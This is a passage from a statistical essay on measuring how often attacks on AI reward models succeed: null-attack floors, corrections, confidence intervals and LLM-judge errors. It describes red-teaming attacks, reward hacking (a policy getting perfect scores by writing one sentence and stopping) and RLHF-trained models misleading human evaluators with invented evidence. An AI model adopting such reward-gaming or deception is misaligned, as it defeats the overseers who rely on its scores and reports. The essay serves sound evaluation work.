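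Both effects make the formula overestimate the floor when a tester puts the average *p* into it. Suppose half the prompts have a *p* of 15 percent and the other half have a *p* of zero, so the average is still 7.5 percent. Four tries then break 24 percent of prompts instead of 27, and 50 tries break 50 percent instead of 98, because the other half never break. If instead a tenth of the prompts have a *p* of 75 percent and the rest have zero, the rate is 10 percent after four tries and stays there. The average success rate of single responses is therefore not enough to predict the floor for many tries, and a tester has to run the null attack with the full number of tries.

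Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in an experiment on chatbots. For each of 100 prompts, they drew 49 responses at each of 49 sampling settings. Single responses succeeded about 20 percent of the time at nearly every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At higher temperatures, *p* fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from a *p* of practically zero to a small positive one, and a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries. If *p* had been 20 percent for every prompt, 49 tries would have produced at least one success on practically all of them at any temperature.

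A tester who keeps the result of every try can work out the rate for any smaller number of tries afterwards. If *c* of *n* tries on a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in eight tries, the estimated chance of at least one success in four tries is 79 percent. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives the prompt-level rate without assuming that prompts are alike. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't make clear how their success rates were calculated, and that a mismatched comparison usually can't be fixed later without detailed records.

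### A rate over 392 tries compared with a rate over one

Their main case is a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. For the 89 percent attack, the researchers drew 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The 31 percent rate came from a single response per prompt.

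If each response to a prompt has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. The two rates therefore measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better. The researchers had run the other attack for 500 steps on each prompt but used only the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, counting a prompt as a success if any of 392 versions from those steps succeeded.

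Chouldechova and colleagues also ran what amounts to a null attack for a study that had compared 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each. In that study, single responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to unaltered prompts had succeeded 31 percent of the time. When they drew 50 responses to each unaltered prompt, 83 percent of the prompts had at least one success. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88 percent on this model, and many of the others had stayed below 60 percent. Most of the methods' apparent effect could have come from the number of tries.

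The comparison is weaker because the judges differed and the 83 percent figure comes from a temperature of 2.0, which gives unusually varied responses. Someone testing a reward model should run the null attack at the same sampling settings as the responses that set the baseline. Otherwise, the different settings act as a mild attack, and the estimated rate of chance successes is too high.

### Which try counts

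When an attacker has several tries, the rate also depends on which of them the tester counts. The tester can take the response with the highest proxy score, or choose one using an auxiliary signal, such as how much two reward models disagree about it. The tester can also check the gold score of every try, counting the prompt as a success if any of them is an exploit, which in effect selects by gold score.

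An optimizer without access to the gold score can select only by the proxy score or an auxiliary signal. If 50 responses include an exploit but a good response has a higher proxy score, best-of-n returns the good one.

The rule for selecting a response has a large effect on the floor. If both scores are normally distributed, the 85 percent agreement of the earlier reward model implies a correlation of about 0.89 between them. Under that assumption, when the attacker must submit the response with the highest proxy score, the pairwise floor is 7.5 percent for one try, about 8 percent for four and about 3 percent for 50. The floor eventually falls because the top-scoring response among many ordinary ones is usually very good. Selection by the gold score gave 98 percent for 50 independent tries. The two rates differ because nearly every sample of 50 contains at least one misranked response, but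 an optimizer would choose one only about 3 percent of the time.

An auxiliary signal falls somewhere in between, depending on how well it tracks the gold score. In the comparison with 392 tries, the scoring model used to pick the response had the same kind of training as the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge to pick instead, the success rate was only modestly higher, so picking with such a scoring model works nearly as well as picking by the gold score.

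Bukharin and colleagues chose among Adv-RM's four tries by how much two reward models disagreed. This disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one on Adv-RM's responses (−0.70). Going by those figures, selecting by disagreement would help the attack much more than the null attack. But the paper uses one symbol for both the gap between the two scores and a weighted difference, in which the second reward model's score counts about ten times as much as the target's. Selecting by the weighted difference mostly means picking the response with the lowest score from the second reward model. This would find bad ordinary responses too, so the success rate expected by chance would depend on which version was used.

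The floor must therefore come from a null attack with the same number of tries and the same selection as the attack. The methods that Bukharin and colleagues compared differed in both, so each would need its own floor. For Adv-RM under the strict rule, the missing null attack hardly matters. Selection can only find a success if at least one try succeeds, so the floor can't exceed the chance that at least one of four ordinary responses meets the rule. If scores are normally distributed, that chance is 4.9 percent even when the reward model's scores are unrelated to quality, while Adv-RM's rate on test prompts was 100 percent. For a method with 50 tries, the limit rises to 47 percent, and a missing null attack would be a serious gap.

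Filtering can raise a rate in a similar way. Adv-RM keeps only responses that score above the reference average on the target and have unusually high disagreement. Without this filter, its strict rate on training prompts fell from 92.91 to 73.27 percent. The filter doesn't use the gold score, so a real optimizer could apply it. But if a filter removes every response to a prompt, the prompt should stay in the denominator as a failure. A rate calculated only on the remaining prompts would measure how well the filter predicts success.

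### Correcting for the floor

The usual correction comes from insecticide tests, where some insects die without any poison. W. S. Abbott published it in 1925. If a share *F* of prompts would succeed by chance, and the attack breaks a share *A* of the remaining prompts, the observed rate is *F* + (1 − *F*)*A*. Solving for *A* gives Abbott's formula:

$$A=\frac{\text{observed}-F}{1-F}$$

Suppose an attack with four tries succeeds on 40 percent of prompts, and the floor, the success rate expected by chance, is 27 percent. The corrected rate is (40 − 27)/(100 − 27) = 13/73, or about 18 percent. This is higher than the 13-point difference because the denominator includes only the 73 percent of prompts not expected to succeed by chance.

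The formula assumes that success by chance and success by attack are independent. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 50 would succeed by chance and 50 would succeed through the attack alone. If the two are independent, 75 prompts succeed in total, and the formula correctly gives 50 percent. If they are the same 50 prompts, the observed rate is 50 percent and the corrected rate is zero. If the two groups don't overlap, the corrected rate is 100 percent. Overlap seems likely for reward models, since a prompt on which the model ranks ordinary responses badly is probably also an easy target, and this would make the corrected rate too low.

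*Bivariate Stochastic Modeling of Functional Response With Natural Mortality* (Faddy, Fenlon and Skirvin, 2010) gives a biological example of the problem. The study measured how many spider mites a predatory mite eats in a day, with 25 predator-free plant stems as controls. The control stems each started with 40 spider mites and lost 6.9 on average, but the losses ranged from 2 to 19, and their variance was about three times what independent deaths would produce. A model that let predation and natural mortality interact gave a lower estimate of predation than Abbott's formula, although both models fitted the total losses equally well. The correction erred in the other direction there, so dependence can bias it either way.

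Attacks on reward models also differ from poison because an attack can fail on a prompt where ordinary sampling would have succeeded. The attacker's responses replace the ordinary ones, whereas spraying an insect that would have died anyway doesn't save it. StyleAdv, which rewrites responses in another style, had a success rate of zero, so its corrected rate would be negative with any positive floor. A likely reason is that the reward model gave the rewritten responses low scores. Testers should report negative values unchanged, since raising them to zero would bias an average over several attacks upwards.

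If the attack and the null attack use the same prompts, a tester can avoid assuming that their successes are independent by counting the prompts that only the attack breaks and those that only the null attack breaks. For example, if the attack breaks 40 of 100 prompts, the null attack breaks 27, and 20 of these are the same prompts, then 20 break only under the attack and 7 only under the null attack. These counts still depend on chance in each run, but they show the overlap, which the corrected rate does not.

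The correction is of little use when the floor is very high. With a floor of 98 percent, an observed rate of 98.5 percent gives a corrected rate of 25 percent, and 99 percent gives 50 percent. A half-point change, less than one prompt in a test of 128, doubles the answer. For insecticide tests on mosquitoes, *Reviewing the WHO Tube Bioassay Methodology* applied Abbott's formula when between 5 and 20 percent of the untreated mosquitoes died, and discarded and repeated the test when 20 percent or more died. The limit for reward models need not be exactly 20 percent, but by that standard a pairwise test with four tries and a floor of 27 percent would already be unusable. Requiring a larger gap between the scores or allowing fewer tries would lower the floor before any correction.

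### Sampling error

Bukharin and colleagues report Adv-RM's rate on test prompts as 100 percent, with a standard error of 0.00. The zero is an artifact of the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of observations. This gives zero whenever the observed rate is 0 or 100 percent, even for a single observation. *Proportions and Rates*, a statistics textbook chapter, recommends the formula only when there are at least five successes and five failures and the rate is between roughly 10 and 90 percent.

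An exact interval avoids the problem by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. If the true rate is *L*, the chance of 128 successes in 128 independent prompts is *L*¹²⁸. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which this chance is 2.5 percent:

$$L^{128}=0.025,\qquad L\approx 0.97$$

So the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 97 percent. Human annotators also judged Adv-RM successful every time against the Skywork reward model, again with a standard error of 0.00, but they rated only about 50 samples per method. For 50 successes out of 50, the lower bound is about 93 percent. Zero successes on 128 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 percent.

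The Wilson interval is a good approximation that needs no special software:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96, so the interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is calculated from each possible true rate rather than from the observed rate, which is why the interval still has width when the observed rate is 100 percent. For 128 out of 128 and 50 out of 50, it gives nearly the same lower bounds as the exact method.

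The choice of interval matters when success rates are low. The over-optimized policy had a strict rate of 1.34 percent, with a standard error of 1.02 percentage points. The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would run from −0.7 to 3.3 percent, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval for 128 observations runs from 0.3 to 5.2 percent.

Showing that an attack beats the floor means comparing two uncertain rates. *Analysis of binary outcomes*, another textbook chapter, recommends Fisher's exact test for small samples. Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 50 prompts and a null attack on 4 of 50 different prompts. The attack's rate is three times as high, but Fisher's test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If both attacks use the same prompts, a paired test is more appropriate.

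The corrected rate is less certain than either of the rates behind it. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticized the habit of keeping the standard error of the uncorrected rate, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, a study of a fungus that kills earthworms, uses a formula that includes the error in the floor. With *T* for the observed rate, it is

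$$\text{SE}(A)^2=\frac{1}{(1-F)^2}\left[\text{SE}(T)^2+\left(\frac{1-T}{1-F}\right)^2\text{SE}(F)^2\right]$$

The attack with an observed rate of 40 percent and a floor of 27 percent, each measured on 128 separate prompts, has a corrected rate of 18 percent. The standard error is 4.3 points for the observed rate and 7.4 points for the corrected rate. The 95 percent interval for the corrected rate therefore runs from about 3 to 32 percent. Using the observed rate's standard error would have narrowed it to 9 to 26 percent.

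The null attack should therefore be about as large as the real one. Rosenheim and Hoy found that the best design generally has as many control replications as treatment replications, or slightly fewer. The attack's own results may also help to estimate the rate of success by chance. Malaquias and Reisig compared Abbott's correction with a statistical model that estimated natural survival together with the effect of each dose, and the joint model performed better on 196 of 200 simulated datasets. For a reward model, the equivalent is to run the attack at several strengths, because the weakest runs' successes will be mostly due to chance.

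Picking the best of several attacks adds a bias that these intervals don't account for. Suppose ten attacks all have a true success rate of 20 percent, and a tester tries each on its own set of 128 prompts. The highest of the ten observed rates will be about 25 percent on average, just by chance. Rerunning the attack with the highest rate on new prompts removes this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the best attack's rate on the prompts used to choose it and its rate on new prompts as estimates of different quantities. They also point out that some papers use "Top-1" for the rate of the single best attack, while others use it for the share of prompts that at least one attack breaks.

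### Many tries on few prompts

The intervals above assume independent observations, but responses to the same prompt are not independent. Zhang and colleagues' attack on their Qwen-based target succeeded in 92.9 percent of 800 responses, eight for each of 100 prompts. If each response had succeeded independently with that probability, all eight responses to a prompt would almost never fail, but this happened for six prompts. Those six account for 48 of the 57 failures, so failure depended mostly on the prompt.

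Treating the 800 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95 percent interval of 91–95 percent. Calculating a success rate for each of the 100 prompts, then working out the standard error from how much those rates vary, gives about 2.4 points and an interval of roughly 88–98 percent. The 800 responses carry about as much information about the success rate as 110 independent ones would.

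Treating repeated tries on the same prompt as independent is a mistake biologists call pseudo-replication. *Laboratory Evaluation of Contact and Feeding Deterrent Effects of Selected Essential Oils* describes an experiment with ten insects in each dish and treats the dish, rather than the insect, as the unit of analysis, because insects in the same dish share its conditions. For a reward model, the prompt corresponds to the dish. A prompt-level rate has only one outcome per prompt, so a Wilson or exact interval with *n* equal to the number of prompts is fine. The prompts must be distinct, since ten rewordings of one question would also form a cluster.

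For estimating an attempt-level rate, adding prompts usually helps more than adding tries per prompt. One response to each of 800 different prompts would have reduced the standard error to about 0.9 points with the same number of responses, but it would not have provided an estimate of how often eight tries succeed.

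## Who decides that the response is really bad?

Testing more prompts reduces the sampling error of a success rate, but it doesn't remove errors in the gold score, which can be much larger. Bukharin and colleagues tried the synonym-swapping attack Textfooler on a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters. The success rate was 19.6 percent according to human raters, 56 percent according to the language model DeepSeek-R1, and 2 percent according to the language model Llama 405B.

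### Three judges of the same attacks

The table gives the success rates in percent for three attacks on three reward models.

| Reward model | Attack | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Textfooler | 19.61 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B | Over-optimized policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Textfooler | 13.2 | 27 | 1 |
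| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Over-optimized policy | 23.64 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83.01 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | Textfooler | 17.86 | 38 | 2 |
| Nemotron 340B | Over-optimized policy | 17.65 | 23 | 19 |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 78.85 | 76 | 82 |

Every judge ranks Adv-RM first against the Skywork, 70B and 340B models, but the judges disagree about the order of the other two attacks. DeepSeek-R1 always ranks Textfooler above the over-optimized policy, while Llama 405B always ranks it below. The choice of judge also affects which reward model looks robust. With Llama 405B as judge, Adv-RM has a success rate of 24 percent against the 70B model and 82 percent against the 340B model, but the human raters found no clear difference between the two.

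The language models judged pairs of responses to 128 prompts. Requiring a response to win whether it is shown first or second guards against position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 was the only judge that gave the same verdict in both orders more than 60 percent of the time when the answers were similar.

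The four human annotators didn't know which attack had produced a response. Their percentages match whole-number counts out of 50 to 56 pairs (83.01 percent is 44 out of 53), but the paper doesn't explain how the four annotators' verdicts were combined into one.

Counting ties and inconsistent verdicts as failed attacks can hide real successes. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that such protocols can turn moderate differences in quality into ties. Suppose 100 attack responses are all slightly worse than the responses they are compared with, but in 40 of the pairs the judge picks whichever response comes first. At most 60 of the attacks can then count as successes. This undercounting probably affects Textfooler more than Adv-RM, because Textfooler's responses are close copies of the originals.

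### What each source of gold scores gets wrong

A simulated gold reward model is inexpensive to run, and in a synthetic experiment it is right by definition because the target was trained on its labels. The success rate then measures departures from the gold model, whose scores may differ from human judgment. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the gold model in their synthetic experiments. Human raters later confirmed 83 percent of Adv-RM's attacks on that same model, and some of those attacks put gibberish in the middle of a long text. A synthetic experiment with this gold model would miss such an exploit, because the gold score would be high too.

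Human raters make more mistakes when the responses come from a policy that has learned to get high scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model against a reward model that imitated human evaluations. Evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage. They accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it, although the model had hardly become more accurate. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to check each program and could run it, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

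If these evaluators had provided the gold score, each wrong answer they accepted would have counted as a missed exploit. They would have caught 59 percent of wrong answers before the training and only 35 percent after it. They would probably catch more with more time, and cruder exploits, such as responses without punctuation, are easier to spot.

Language-model judges can rate far more responses than people can, but their verdicts often differ from human ones even without an attack. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34 percent of comparisons between chatbots. An attacker can increase the disagreement. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports successful attacks on judges that grade single answers and on judges that compare two, and near-empty answers also fool some judges.

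Style doesn't affect a comparison with an exact answer key, but the key may check only part of a response. A correct final number counts as a good response even if the reasoning is nonsense. For programs, the key is usually a set of tests, and Wen and colleagues found that their trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. A key can also reject correct answers because of their format, and these would then be wrongly counted as exploits. Many prompts, such as requests for advice, have no exact answer.

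### How judge errors change the rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real exploits that it counts as exploits. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as exploits. If the true success rate is α, a share α of attempts are real exploits and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. It also counts a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The expected observed rate is therefore

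$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both have a true rate of 50 percent. The judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the expected observed rates are 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent on A, compared with 90 and 30 percent on B. The judge therefore misses more of A's exploits and wrongly flags more of B's ordinary responses, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

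With system B's error rates, a true rate of zero would appear as 30 percent and a true rate of 100 percent as 90 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This judge overestimates true rates below 75 percent, underestimates those above, and is right only at 75 percent, where its two kinds of error cancel. Two judges can therefore report similar rates, as the human raters and Llama 405B did for Adv-RM against the 340B model, while disagreeing about many individual responses.

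For reward models, the formula needs a small change, because the tester reads the proxy score directly. Only responses with a high enough proxy score can count as exploits, whatever the judge decides. If a share *h* of attempts meets the proxy condition, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(h-\alpha)$$

When *h* is 60 percent, system B's expected rate falls from 60 to 48 percent. The simpler formula is right when every attempt meets the proxy condition, or when the tester calculates the rate only over attempts that do.

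Repeated tries make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 64 percent of the time. The error rates must therefore refer to the same unit as the success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service-style transaction agents, treats its correction as only a rough illustration because it combined error rates for patterns of failure with a success rate for single turns.

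### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the simpler formula for α gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) for system A and (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) for system B. Both give the correct 50 percent.

If the judge catches every exploit, the Rogan-Gladen formula has the same form as Abbott's. Abbott's formula removes real exploits that would have turned up without an attack, whereas Rogan-Gladen corrects for the judge's mistakes. A tester who needs both should first apply Rogan-Gladen to the rates for the attack and the null attack, then use the corrected rates in Abbott's formula.

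*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires the TPR to exceed the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags exploits no more often than other responses, and the denominator is zero. The corrected rate is also imprecise when the TPR is only slightly higher. With a TPR of 55 percent and an FPR of 45 percent, the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. An observed rate of 50 percent on 128 prompts has a standard error of 4.4 points, which would become 44 points after correction.

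The error rates themselves are also estimates. Let *n* be the number of attempts that the judge rated, *m*₁ the number of human-labelled exploits and *m*₀ the number of human-labelled responses that aren't exploits. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error as

$$\text{SE}(\hat\alpha)^2=\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

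For system B, with 128 judged prompts and 50 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate has a standard error of 9.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the uncorrected rate. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 31 to 69 percent. If people had judged 100 random attempts instead, the standard error would have been 5 points.

### Measuring judge errors on attacked responses

Correcting a success rate with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting it. If a tester measures the judge's error rates on system B and applies them to system A, the corrected rate for A is (46 − 30)/60, or 27 percent. The uncorrected 46 percent is much closer to the true rate.

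Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong answers for Gemma (TPR minus FPR was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

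The results for Adv-RM and Textfooler also show that a judge's errors depend on the attack and the target. If the human ratings are correct, Llama 405B flagged nearly all of Adv-RM's exploits of the Skywork model but at most 29 percent of its exploits of the 70B model (24 of 83 points). On the same assumption, DeepSeek-R1's FPR on Textfooler's attacks on Skywork was at least 45 percent. It flagged 56 percent of attempts, but only 19.6 percent were real exploits, so at least 36.4 points were false positives among the other 80.4 percent of attempts. Only about 50 pairs had human ratings, but if the true exploit rate were 32 percent, near the top of its 95 percent interval, the FPR would be at least 35 percent.

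Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. A high score on ordinary responses is not enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four jailbreak judges against human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many of their results were close to chance. For unaltered harmful prompts, one judge was 45 percent accurate on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58 percent on those from Gemma-27B.

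These accuracies probably overstate the problem for outputs in general, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, were mostly missing. For the same reason, the study can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed. Its correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful, so it can only lower the rate. To estimate the true rate, testers also need human labels for outputs that the first judge did not flag.

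### When the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes

A judge may rate highly the same bad responses as the reward model under attack, in which case the test misses the exploits it is supposed to find. Suppose a judge recognizes gibberish but not invented evidence, and an attacker uses each on half the prompts. If every attack works, the observed success rate is 50 percent. The developer then fixes the gibberish problem, and a new attacker successfully uses invented evidence on every prompt. The observed rate falls to zero, although the true rate is still 100 percent.

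Shared mistakes can come from shared training data. A reward model learns from human preferences, so it can pick up the weaknesses of human raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the language model never had access to the people who later evaluated it, but what it had learned from the reward model still misled them. A common base model is another possible cause. Llama 405B missed most of Adv-RM's exploits of Llama-Nemotron 70B, which also comes from the Llama family, and did much better with the other two targets. The common base may explain this difference, but gibberish in the middle of a long text may also be easy to overlook.

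Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Judges that were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall were right on only 17 to 30 percent of the outputs that all the other judges misjudged.

A reported rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and flags none of 128 attempts as exploits. The corrected rate is zero for any positive TPR. But if human labels show that the judge catches 20 percent of exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because the judge would then flag only 2.8 percent of attempts on average and could plausibly flag none of the 128. Without human labels, the TPR could be zero and the true rate could be anything, which is the central point of *Catching One in Five*.

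Using the judge inside the attack usually biases the count upwards. An attack that searches for responses that the judge scores low will find bad responses, but also good ones that the judge underrates, and the judge will count both as exploits. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one attack generated up to 10,000 outputs per prompt and kept the one that a judge rated most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

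Adv-RM's synthetic experiment carries a milder form of this risk. Its attacker searched for responses that scored low on a second reward model, which was trained on the gold model's labels, so the two reward models probably underrate some of the same responses. The experiments on real reward models avoid this direct overlap because people and separate language models judged the results.

### How many human labels are needed?

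Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with many verdicts from a judge. People label a random sample of the attack's attempts, and the judge rates both that sample and all the other attempts. The estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}}-r_{\text{sample}})$$

where *ȳ* is the success rate according to the human labels and the two *r* terms are the judge's success rates on all the attempts and on the sample. For example, people find that 40 percent of the sample are exploits, while the judge's rate is 50 percent on the sample and 56 percent overall. The sample seems to contain slightly too few exploits, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 46 percent. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance. For a useless judge λ is close to zero, and the estimate is just the human success rate.

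This makes PPI++ much more stable than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is poor. It was the only type of estimator that put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology comparison, although it estimated the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

The number of labels depends on the judge and on the precision required. Take a true rate of 50 percent, a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 30 percent, and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. For a 95 percent interval ten points wide, the standard formulas give these numbers:

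| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 380 |
| Rogan-Gladen, equal numbers of exploits and other responses | about 640 |
| PPI++ | about 240 |

Rogan-Gladen needs more human labels than estimating the success rate from human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores the success rate among the labeled responses. Lee and colleagues give a demanding condition for when it beats human labels alone. Even with a true rate of 50 percent, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of response has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off.

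*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge whose verdicts have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with human labels. At that level, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth about 150 human labels alone. The judge in the table has a squared correlation of 0.375.

Prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the human labels come from a set with a different success rate, as Lee and colleagues show. Rogan-Gladen can handle a different success rate, but only if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, and a new attack can change both. Reusing labels from another attack is therefore risky with either method. Bukharin and colleagues compared nine combinations of attack and reward model, so collecting 240 new labels for each would require 2,160 labels. With only 50 labels per combination and a true rate of 50 percent,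 the margin of error is about 14 points for human labels alone and 11 points when they are combined with the judge in the table.

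## How is the attacker's effort measured and limited?

A success rate also depends on the attack budget, which is the effort the tester allows the attacker. Tiwari and colleagues attacked the Qwen process reward model by inserting 100 tokens into flawed solutions, which lowered the average score. They then trained a policy on the same model's scores. Within 100 training steps, the policy was getting perfect scores while solving none of the problems, because it had learned to write one harmless opening sentence and stop. Limits of 100 tokens and 100 training steps are both budgets, but they can't be converted into a common unit.

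### Samples and reward queries

The simplest budget is a number of responses per prompt. It is easy to reproduce, and a tester needs it to measure the noise floor, because retries alone raise the success rate. But it doesn't count any work the attacker did before its first response. Adv-RM generated only four responses per prompt, compared with 50 or 100 for Textfooler, but it had already trained against the target.

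A reward query is one reading of the target's score. Queries are the natural unit of effort when an attacker reaches the reward model through an interface that limits or charges for requests. In best-of-n, every sample takes one query. In reinforcement learning, the total is the number of training steps times the number of responses per step, but the number of responses per step is not always clear. Bukharin and colleagues trained their attacker with a batch size of 64 and four responses per prompt. If their over-optimized policy used the same settings, its 150 steps took 9,600 queries if each batch had 64 responses, or 38,400 if each had 64 prompts.

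This count excludes queries to other models, which can greatly affect the success rate. Adv-RM's strict success rate on training prompts was 92.91 percent when the second reward model's score had about ten times the weight of the target's, but 16.41 percent when the weights were equal.

### Optimization steps and inserted tokens

An attacker who has the reward model's weights can compute gradients, which estimate how the score would change if any token were different. One gradient step therefore gives much more information than one query. Tiwari and colleagues used 1,000 gradient steps to optimize a single string on eight flawed solutions. The number of steps doesn't account for restarts, the number of examples per step, or the size of the target. A step against a model with 7 billion parameters takes roughly five times as much computation as one against a model with 1.5 billion.

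Steps are also hard to compare with samples. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested matching 392 samples with 392 versions from a 500-step attack, but this equalizes only the number of outputs judged. Each step still takes more effort than a sample, because it needs a gradient calculation and a round of trial replacements as well as the generation.

The amount a reinforcement-learning step changes the policy depends on the batch size, the learning rate and any penalty on change. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bukharin and colleagues trained their over-optimized policy for 240 steps in the real setting and 150 in the synthetic one, three times the best number of steps in each. Under that rule, a reward model that withstands optimization for longer also faces a longer attack.

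A limit on inserted tokens restricts the response but is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The table gives the average scores that Tiwari and colleagues' search reached on the eight solutions it used.

| Inserted tokens | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

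Only the smaller Skywork model's scores rise steadily with the token limit. On the Qwen model, every search did worse than inserting nothing, which is always an option for an attacker allowed "up to 100 tokens", so the searches used their allowance poorly. The token count also doesn't measure how much freedom the attacker has with each token. When the researchers let the search insert a single vector that didn't have to correspond to a real token, the smaller Skywork model's scores rose substantially.

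### KL divergence

KL divergence measures the result of the attacker's work, however the attacker got there. If π is the attacker's distribution of responses to a prompt and π₀ is the reference policy's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A paper should state whether its figure is per response or per token, since 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response.

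For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, so that a random response from the reference policy has a rank *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* ranks has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log *u* under that density is −1/*n*. The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n\,u^{\,n-1}\right)\right]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

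| Samples *n* | KL (nats) | Chance of outscoring one reference response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
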